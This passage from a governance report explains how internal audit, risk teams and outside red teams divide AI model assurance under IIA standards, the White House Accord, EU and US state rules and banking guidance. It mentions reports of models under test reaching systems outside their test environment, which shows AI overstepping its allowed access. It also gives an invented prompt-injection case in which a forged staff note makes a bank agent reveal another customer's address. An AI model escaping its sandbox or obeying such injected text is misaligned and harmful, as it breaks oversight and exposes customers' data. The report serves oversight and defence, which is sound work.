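# Dividing the assurance of AI models between internal audit, second-line teams and external adversarial testers

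## Who tests an AI model, who audits the testing, and why the two are different jobs

Organisations that build or use AI models pay people to attack those models. These testers may come from a specialist firm or from the organisation's own risk and security teams. They try to make the model do something it should not, such as explain how to build a weapon or disclose a customer's account details, before someone malicious does. Their results go to managers and, in some form, to the board of directors. Board members can seldom judge an attack report themselves, so someone has to tell them whether to trust the testing. In most large companies, that is the job of internal audit, a department that examines how the organisation governs itself and controls its risks, and that answers to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

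AI laboratories now face the same division of labour as banks and insurers, especially because six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### The three lines

Companies commonly divide these roles using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's standard-setting body, revised in 2020. The first line is the teams that build, run and own a system and its safeguards. The second line is the risk, compliance, security or model-validation teams that set rules for the first line, test its work and report to management. The third line is internal audit. Outside auditors, external testers and regulators are outside all three lines. The table gives an example of each line at a laboratory and at a fictional bank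 that has bought a model to run its customer-service agent.

| | AI laboratory | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| First line | The research team that trains the model and builds the filter against dangerous answers | The digital-banking team that writes the agent's instructions and connects it to customer accounts |
| Second line | The risk team that sets the rules for release and attacks the filter before launch | The model-validation team that tests the agent against the bank's policy and can object to its launch |
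| Third line | Internal auditors who tell the board whether the release rules work and whether anyone follows them | Internal auditors who tell the board whether validation would catch a serious weakness |

Which line a team belongs to depends on what it is responsible for, not what it is called. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) gives the example of company lawyers, who belong to the first line if they are themselves responsible for compliance and to the second if they only advise and make no decisions. Likewise, a red team that reports to the head of research may do excellent work, but it is part of the first line and is checking that line's own work.

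The three lines of defence model is widely used but poorly tested. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey he cites of 415 audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. He found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. The existing evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. In one survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that auditors had not visited. Critics add that with several layers of checkers, everyone can end up assuming that somebody else has looked. The model is best treated as a way to assign duties so that gaps become visible, and adopting it does not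 show that a company's controls work.

### What a tester, an evaluator and an auditor each find out

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is an attempt to make a system do what it should not. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes it as a direct, non-statistical method in which testers tailor inputs to the system and see whether any of them produces an undesirable output. One success proves that a weakness exists, but testers can't tell from it how often the weakness appears.

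Robustness evaluation supplies that number. It measures how well a system's performance and safeguards hold up when inputs or conditions change, whether by attack or by accident. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated method and number of tries.

Raji and colleagues use a software standard from the engineering body IEEE to define an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to the applicable rules, plans and procedures. The word "processes" matters most here, because it means that auditors examine the people who test and repair the model as well as the model itself.

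Suppose an external tester pastes into the invented bank's chat window a note forged to look like a message from bank staff, and the agent displays another customer's address. The tester reports that the attack worked and attaches the transcript. Evaluators then write 400 variants of the note, send each one once and count 12 successes, an attack success rate of 3% (these figures are also invented). They might also send the agent misspelled and half-finished sentences like those honest customers write, since a safeguard can fail without an attack. The auditor can start work without the tester's or the evaluators' results. She asks whether the bank's own test plan covered forged staff messages before launch, who decided what went into the plan, who received the tester's report, and whether anyone reran the attack after the repair.

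The auditor's conclusion may differ sharply from the tester's. Even if a tester had just broken the bank's agent with a forged note, she could judge the controls to be good if the validation team had found the same attack in a scheduled test, fixed the weakness within two weeks and repeated the attack to check the fix. She could also give a bad audit to an agent that withstood every attack, if nobody had recorded what the attackers tried.

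She gives the board assurance. The glossary of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's rulebook, defines assurance as a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence about how governance, risk management and controls compare with established criteria. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) stress in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that evidence has to back the statement. A transcript of a successful attack is evidence, but it is not assurance by itself. Someone independent must compare it with a criterion, such as the bank's rule that the agent never discloses one customer's details to another, and draw a conclusion for people who cannot check for themselves. Auditors call a gap between the rule and the agent's behaviour a finding.

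### How the idea reached AI developers

The term "internal audit" has two meanings in writing about AI. The earlier literature used the looser one, which covers any audit by an organisation's own staff. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, used it this way. They wanted to catch harm before launch, whereas outside auditors usually arrived after release and could often examine only a system's outputs, not its training data or intermediate versions. Their method has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Their auditors do the adversarial testing themselves, using a list of ways the product could fail, and then write the repair plan with the engineers. Raji and colleagues concede that such auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and they treat internal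 audit as one check among several.

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, brought in the stricter meaning from corporate governance, where internal audit is a specific function, independent of management, that reports to the board. His 2022 article assigned AI companies' teams to the three lines. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for the third line, internal audit, at the laboratories that build the most capable models. The people who develop a model often evaluate it too, he argues, and they have strong reasons to release it quickly. Several laboratories have promised to pause if their safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause would cost so much that everyone involved has a motive to find the safeguards adequate. Unless someone has the job of looking for flaws in the evaluations, some will stay hidden. Schuett found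 no public evidence of an internal audit function at the frontier developers. The big technology companies did appear to have one, though he thought it often neglected AI's risks to society.

Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. It causes friction and might delay a release by weeks or months, senior managers can gain informal control over it, and its value depends on the ability of individual auditors. He thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. His argument rests on incentives and on experience in other industries, because there was no AI laboratory with such a function to study, and he describes his reasoning in the 2022 article as theoretical. Gomez and colleagues, who took up the practical design questions in December 2025, found that outside evaluators were checking particular capabilities and safeguards of frontier models, but there was still little sign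 that anyone was providing assurance over governance as a whole.

### Why internal audit answers to the board

The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. According to Schuett, the company therefore needs two separate channels to the board. The chief risk officer, who leads risk management, reports how large the risks are. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports how far the board should trust that assessment, and may say that its method is flawed.

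An outside firm could in principle do the same, but Schuett argues that outsiders may lack context, that a company may not want to show them sensitive research, and that their audits usually cover a single point in time. He recommends using both internal and external auditors so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The risk that managers will come to control an in-house team is a good reason to follow his recommendation.

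Internal audit needs what the IIA calls organisational independence, and Standard 7.1 of its rulebook sets out the requirements. The chief audit executive reports directly to the board, and the board, not management, authorises her appointment and removal. The board also gives her opportunities to speak to it without senior managers present. At least once a year she must confirm to the board that the function is still independent, and she must disclose any incident that may have impaired its independence. For everyday administration she normally reports to an executive, preferably the chief executive. The IIA warns against an audit head reporting to the finance chief while auditing the treasury department that the finance chief runs. The equivalent at an AI laboratory would be reporting to the chief of research while auditing the research division's safety tests.

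Standard 7.1 also lists situations that may impair independence, and most of them apply easily to AI. Managers might narrow an audit whose scope the board has approved, refuse access to an unreleased model or to the people who tested it, press an auditor to soften a finding about a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), or cut the budget until the audit function can no longer do its work.

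Independence in this sense describes the function's place in the organisation. Objectivity, which the IIA treats separately, concerns the individual auditor's judgment. It requires that nobody test a safeguard they helped to design, because people look less critically at their own work and miss its faults. The IIA calls this self-review bias. Under Standard 2.2, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired for any activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. If she ran the project that produced the bank agent's refusal rules in March, she cannot give assurance on them in September. The rules on advice are less strict. Internal auditors may advise on a new safeguard, but before the function audits it, the chief audit executive must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and choose the staff accordingly. If the chief audit executive has temporarily run an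 AI risk programme herself, an independent third party must provide the assurance during that time and for 12 months afterwards.

These rules bind only internal auditors, but the same bias affects other teams. A validation team that writes a filter and then tests it has the same blind spot. Auditors who help draw up a joint repair plan, as Raji and colleagues propose, come close to the same problem if they later judge the repair.

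### Why auditors seldom carry out the attacks

The IIA's rules do not prohibit internal auditors from attacking a model, and Schuett suggests that those with enough technical skill might test one for deceptive behaviour themselves. But few can do this work, and Standard 3.1 limits auditors to work for which they have or can attain the competence. Schuett sees few candidates who know both auditing and AI, in a profession that developed around finance.

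Given the cost and equipment involved, it also makes sense for auditors to audit governance themselves and obtain tests of the model from others. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model itself as the most expensive kind, because they require scarce AI safety specialists, dedicated evaluation infrastructure and secure access to the model. New jailbreaks and model designs also make the results out of date quickly, so the testers have to start again. Audits of governance, which cover matters such as who may approve a release and who can stop one, use established methods and few special tools. For tests of the model, auditors can use the second line's work or commission an external red team, sometimes through co-sourcing, in which internal audit keeps the plan and the conclusions while outside specialists do part of the work.

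But an auditor who cannot attack a model may also be unable to tell a good attack from a poor one. Suppose external testers report that all 2,000 of their attacks on the invented bank's agent failed. Those attacks might be slight rewordings of a single trick that the agent's builders had blocked months before, and a reader without technical knowledge would not notice. Even when internal audit hires specialists, it therefore needs someone who knows enough to question their method. Otherwise it ends up presenting an outsider's opinion to the board as its own.

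Control over the choice of tests is just as easy to lose. The builders know the system best, but if they advise on what to test, they could steer testers away from its weaknesses to protect the launch date. Schuett relays a criticism from research on banks that a second-line team may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. He proposes that internal audit at AI developers examine how the company decides which evaluations to run, and learn from industry bodies which ones other developers run. External testers face the same problem. In October 2026, after leading laboratories had promised to admit independent evaluators, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the companies still had considerable control over what those evaluators could see and which risks they investigated. Even an honest tester will report on the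 wrong system if given an old version of the agent with its access to customer accounts switched off.

Anyone dividing this work, or judging how it was divided, faces four questions. Who tests which risk? How far may internal audit base its own conclusion on the tester's work, which auditors call reliance? Was the scope of the testing (the model version, kinds of attack, access and effort) enough to support what the board will hear? And did the organisation fix what the testers found, or did someone with the authority to do so formally accept the remaining risk?

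## What current rules ask of AI developers, their internal teams and outside evaluators

Companies that build the largest AI models face some limits on how they divide assurance work. Six of them have signed an accord in Washington, the European Union regulates the models they offer in its market, and three American states have passed laws on how they manage catastrophic risk. Most of these rules require developers to assess their own models and describe what they did. Their requirements for who checks that testing are much weaker. Only Illinois legally requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

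A company that only buys a model, like the invented bank, has none of these developer duties. Its auditors should still know them, because the duties determine what the supplier must disclose about its testing and what it may withhold.

| Instrument | Force in early December 2026 | Role of outside parties |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 | An auditor or evaluator whom the company chooses |
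| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Optional for the developer's own tests; the European Commission may send its experts |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to showing compliance with Article 55 | External evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Optional, but the developer discloses how far it used them |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California |
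| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register by 2029 at the latest | No duty to hire an auditor, but rules for those who audit |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had a recent reason to sign because, as Mascellino reported, all three had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

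The Accord has four layers. In the first, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for models that break into technical systems. In the second, an internal team makes sure these controls work and problems get fixed. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

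The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises compliance and that a company faces no penalty for ignoring its promises.

The four layers look like the three lines with an external auditor added, but it is unclear which line the internal team belongs to. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording, which requires the team to ensure that the controls operate as intended and "that any issues are remediated". Commentators have interpreted this differently. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the team as fixing the issues itself, while Mascellino's account describes it as checking that somebody has fixed them. The team could be internal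 audit if it only checks the repairs, but it is part of management if it makes them.

Under the fourth layer, the board committee is to hear from "the internal and external auditors", so the Accord evidently assumes that internal auditors exist, but it does not say whether they are the team in the second layer or someone else. It also does not require the second-layer team to be independent of the managers whose controls it examines, so a safety group that reports to the head of research would probably qualify. A company carrying out the Accord should decide which kind of team it is creating and tell the board. Otherwise, directors who hear that "the internal team" has checked the controls may think the team is more independent than it is.

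The external role is just as loosely defined. The company may use either an auditor or an evaluator, so it could hire a red team to attack its filters or an accounting firm to check who approved them, and claim either way to have met the third layer. The outsider assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company designed a filter to catch harmful requests only in English, an assessor could truthfully report that it works as intended even though the same requests in Polish get through.

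Only the company and its assessor decide the scope. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads an assessment firm, objects that the signatories defined neither who may carry out an assessment nor what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. She describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls that its own firm helped to design, and issues a favourable report. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the text does omit both definitions. The National Law Review found the same omissions and added that the companies need not publish the results.

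On 3 December 2026 the administration and the six companies agreed on dates (the White House now listed SpaceX in place of xAI). According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

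Under these dates, the companies may hire an auditor a month before they agree on the minimum standards she would judge them by. The board committee may also meet before she has anything to report, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A committee that meets in January will probably review whether the company has set up its four layers, since it will be too early to tell whether they work.

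The White House's December statement further blurred the two roles by describing both the internal team and the external auditor as there to "monitor model safety". Under the Accord, however, the external auditor assesses whether the company's monitoring works. If the auditor took on the monitoring, nobody would be left to assess it.

### Europe: a duty to attack, and a code on who does what

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty on large developers to test their models adversarially. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents, and protect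 the model against theft.

A developer's own red team can do all the testing the article requires, because the recital that explains it refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The developer must describe its adversarial testing in its technical documentation, whoever did the testing. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

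Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's documents leave the developer's compliance in doubt or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, and it chooses both the tester and the questions. This is a reserve power, so developers cannot count on it as a regular check.

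Independent experts drew up the Code of Practice in 2025 to show developers in detail how to comply. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it as evidence that they meet Article 55. Others, including Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, come much closer to the three lines than the drafters of the Accord did. Under Commitment 8 a signatory assigns four responsibilities:

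- **Oversight** of how the company manages systemic risk goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risk goes to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as research and product development.
- **Support and monitoring** go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk assessment and safeguards are adequate.

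Ownership corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports the person responsible for assurance, with external assurance where appropriate. Regulators presume that a company organised this way has met the measure. It may organise itself differently if it can justify the result, and the Code mentions using internal audit "if available". A signatory without an internal audit department is therefore not automatically in breach, but it needs to be able to say who gives the board assurance instead.

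Separately from Commitment 8, the Code requires a signatory to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, skill in evaluating models, and adequate security to protect what they learn. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time.

A developer may do without external evaluators only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks have already passed assessment under the Code, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer explains in its model report to the AI Office why it used no external evaluator, or why the one it chose was qualified.

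The developer still chooses its evaluators but must justify the choice to a regulator. A signatory that hires a good external red team but leaves the assurance post under Commitment 8 empty has fulfilled only part of its commitments.

### American states: disclosure first, then audits

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates large developers mainly through disclosure requirements. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. This compute threshold is ten times the European one, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above it.

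Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that includes its approach to using third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can meet this disclosure duty by saying so.

The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If the developer writes there that outside specialists will attack every new model before release, that commitment becomes enforceable. This gives the company a reason to promise little. It also gives internal audit the obvious task of checking that the company does what it has publicly committed to do.

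New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it is similar to the California and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the three as sharing one core template.

Sources disagree on whether New York law requires an independent audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single one, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the Illinois audit requirement has no counterpart in New York or California, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also calls Illinois unique in this. The lawyers are more likely to be right,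 since they were comparing the statutes for clients who have to obey them. A developer that operates in New York should still check the amended text rather than rely on either account.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to having outsiders verify them.

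The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the final act, includes much of what the Accord's signatories left out. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

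The auditor's report must assess in detail the developer's internal controls and whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. It must also set out the auditor's method and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

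Industry groups disliked the audit clause. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make highly subjective determinations. That worry is fair because the field has so few settled standards. But much of the audit is less subjective than TechNet implied, because the auditor compares what the company did with what the statute and the company's own framework require.

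The greater weakness is that the auditor compares the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote itself, within the headings that the law prescribes. She could certify full compliance with a thin framework. She also doesn't have to attack the model herself. If the framework provides for adversarial tests of a certain kind, she checks that they took place. She may raise in her recommendations whether those tests would have found a serious weakness, but the law does not clearly require her to answer that question.

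Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. Internal audit is well placed to run one. It could check in 2027 whether the company can produce evidence for each promise in its framework, while the company can still fix any gaps without having to publish them.

California will regulate AI auditors under two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. But according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law will have to register. The registration rule applies from 1 January 2029, though Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

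Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The IIA's rule for internal auditors uses the same period. A second, voluntary tier gives some organisations a state credential as Independent Verification Organizations, and Newsom's order raised the possibility of placing them inside frontier AI companies. Developers elsewhere could use these independence tests now when they choose an external auditor under the Accord.

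All of these state laws are politically vulnerable. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and Congress is considering its own bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026.

### What the audit profession requires of its own members

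Internal auditors also have professional obligations, whichever laws apply to their employer. Since 2025 the IIA has been adding Topical Requirements to its general standards. Each sets the minimum that auditors must consider about governance, risk management and controls when they give assurance on a particular subject. Auditors may leave out an item that does not apply, but they must record why. The requirements are only recommended for advisory work.

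Two of the Topical Requirements bear on AI testing. The Cybersecurity Topical Requirement took effect on 5 February 2026, and an auditor at a laboratory would apply it when examining who can copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of an unreleased model. The bank's agent is a less clear case. A forged staff message that makes the agent disclose an address is an attack on a computer system, but the weakness lies in how a language model reads text, which a conventional security checklist may not cover. The auditor has to decide whether the requirement applies and document her decision.

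The Third-Party Topical Requirement, in effect since 15 September 2026, covers relationships with suppliers from selection and contract to monitoring and termination. In an audit of a bank's AI model, it can apply both to the company that sells the bank the model and to the firm the bank hires to attack it, because both are third parties. An auditor who looks only at the seller could miss that nobody checked the testers' qualifications, or that their contract lets them keep customer data.

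The IIA had issued no Topical Requirement on AI by December 2025, and its AI auditing framework is guidance that members do not have to follow. A chief audit executive who reports on adversarial testing therefore has to find her criteria elsewhere. At a developer, she can take them from the company's published framework and, if the company has signed it, the Code of Practice. If the company wrote a criterion itself, she also has to tell the board whether it is demanding enough to be worth auditing against.

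## How bank regulators already divide validation, attack testing and audit

An auditor who needs criteria for AI testing can borrow some from banking, where supervisors have spent fifteen years working out who should challenge a model and who should check that work. Their rules on model risk management deal with models that give wrong answers or that people misuse. Their rules on threat-led penetration testing deal with attacks by criminals and hostile states, which testers imitate on a bank's live systems. Supervisors didn't design either set of rules for language models, but AI laboratories and the companies that buy their models could copy parts of both.

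### Validators test the model, and auditors check the validators

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued guidance on how to control these models. The guiding principle of *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

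The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. Validators, who generally did not help build the model and have no stake in the result, examine its design, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also change the inputs, first slightly and then to extremes, to find out where the model becomes unreliable. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the problems are resolved. The bank should validate a model again after any material change and review every model at least once a year.

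The supervisors thought separate reporting lines helped make validators independent, but they judged independence by actions and outcomes. They accepted that developers do some validation work best, as long as an independent person reviews it critically and adds further checks. One sign of a validator's influence was a record of models the bank had changed because of validation. An auditor at an AI laboratory could similarly check which releases a red team had delayed or changed.

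Internal auditors check that the bank's inventory of models is complete, that validations happened on time, and that someone monitors the limits on each model's use, but they do not repeat the validators' work. They also judge whether the validators are objective, competent and senior enough to report bad news, and they review outside validators as rigorously as the bank's own. Auditors who do carry out validation work should take no part in assessing the overall framework. An AI laboratory could apply the same rule to auditors who join a red-team exercise.

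A bank that hires outsiders should agree a written scope of work with them and name an employee who can understand and evaluate their results. That employee confirms that the outsiders completed all the agreed work and tracks the problems they found.

### What is in force in late 2026, and whether it covers generative AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The new guidance keeps the concept of effective challenge. Under it, internal audit still generally leaves validation to others and evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective.

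The new guidance is looser in most other respects. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It drops the yearly review, the detailed list of audit checks and the rule about auditors who validate models. An American auditor who wants to keep these now has to persuade her bank to write them into its own policy.

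A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The invented bank's customer-service agent would therefore fall outside the guidance. The agent would also have fitted SR 11-7 poorly, because both texts define a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", and a reply to a customer is not a quantitative estimate.

The excluded systems remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. But those expectations don't specify who should run attack tests on an agent or how often. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. On 9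 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA, still described that step as planned.

British supervisors set a wider scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking their risk; governance; model development and use; independent validation; and measures to reduce the remaining risk. They apply whatever technology the model uses and whether the bank built or bought it.

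The Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "output". The output need not be a number, so a language model can meet the definition. The principles concern models that inform business decisions. A bank might argue that this excludes an agent that only explains the bank's opening hours, but it could hardly argue the same for an agent that decides whether to block a card.

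SS1/23 also applies only to firms permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so a smaller British bank may fall outside it. Firms within it make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects them to assess themselves against the principles at least once a year. An auditor can test that self-assessment, so SS1/23 is the more useful of the two current texts for auditing a bank's AI agent.

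Neither country's supervisors require validators to be in the second line. In its summary of the British roles, the accounting firm Forvis Mazars says validators can work in the first line, the second line or an outside supplier, provided they are independent of the people who build the model.

### One threat-led test from start to finish

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates technology risk at financial firms. Under Articles 24 to 27, all but the smallest firms must have independent testers, internal or external, test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The firms that matter most to the financial system must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though regulators can change the interval.

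An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. A threat-led test follows a whole attack through an organisation's people, processes and technology. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the procedure for threat-led tests. It mirrors TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for such tests, which firms may keep using where it is consistent with the law.

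| Step | Who does it | Who approves it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope document | Control team | The bank's board, then the authority | Within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence report | Outside intelligence supplier | Authority | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack plan | Testers | Control team and authority | Before the attack |
| Attack on live systems | Testers | All parties except the defenders agree when it ends | At least 12 weeks |
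| Testers' report | Testers | Authority checks that it is complete | Within 4 weeks of the attack's end |
| Defenders' report and replay | Defenders, with the testers for the replay | Authority checks that the report is complete | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
| Summary and remediation plan | Bank | Authority approves the summary | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports |
| Attestation | Authority | | After the bank submits its documents |

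The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints someone to lead a control team, which runs the test from inside and should be as small as possible. Only this team, the board, the testers, the intelligence supplier and the authority may know about the test, and they use a code name for it where possible. The bank's defenders must not know, because they would be more alert than on a normal day. Internal auditors are not among those told, so they will probably hear about the test only after the attack, unless one of them sits on the control team.

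The control team proposes the scope in a document that lists every function the bank has identified as critical or important, with a reason for including or excluding each one. The board and the authority must both approve the document, so the team can't quietly leave out a weak system that supports one of these functions. This safeguard is weaker for functions the bank hasn't identified as critical or important, since they aren't on the list.

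A separate supplier of threat intelligence then studies who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees. The supplier must come from outside the bank even if the testers are the bank's own staff. If one firm supplies both the intelligence and the testers, it must keep the two groups apart. The supplier's report must include scenarios that threaten the availability of services, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. The leader of the control team chooses at least three scenarios from the supplier's proposals, and no more than one may rest on a speculative future threat. These rules stop testers from just choosing the attacks they are best at. An AI laboratory could get the same benefit by asking someone other than its red team to track new jailbreaks and decide which ones the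 team must try.

The testers attack for at least 12 weeks, aim for agreed targets called flags, and report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and the testers must record it. Without that help, the testers could spend all their time on one strong outer barrier and never test anything behind it. The equivalent for an AI model would be to switch off an outer filter so that testers can see how the model behaves without it.

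When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The defenders report which steps they detected, with log entries as evidence, and then replay the attack with the testers. The two groups also work together on weaknesses that the test revealed or could not reach. For each finding, the bank's remediation plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, its expected completion, the people responsible, and the risk of not fixing it.

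Finally, the authority issues an attestation. It records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack, the documents the authority examined, and whether the bank used internal testers. It confirms that the bank followed the rules for the test, but not that the bank is secure or that anyone has made the repairs, since the bank has submitted only a plan for them. Directors could easily misread "the regulator attested our test" as confirming either.

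The Commission's regulation gives internal audit no role in the test. But DORA requires the bank's internal auditors to have enough technical knowledge to audit how it manages technology risk, and it requires a formal process for following up their critical findings. During the test, officials from the authority challenge the bank's choices. An AI company acting under the White House Accord has no such officials, so internal audit is the obvious candidate to question the scope the company's managers propose.

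### When a bank must use outside testers

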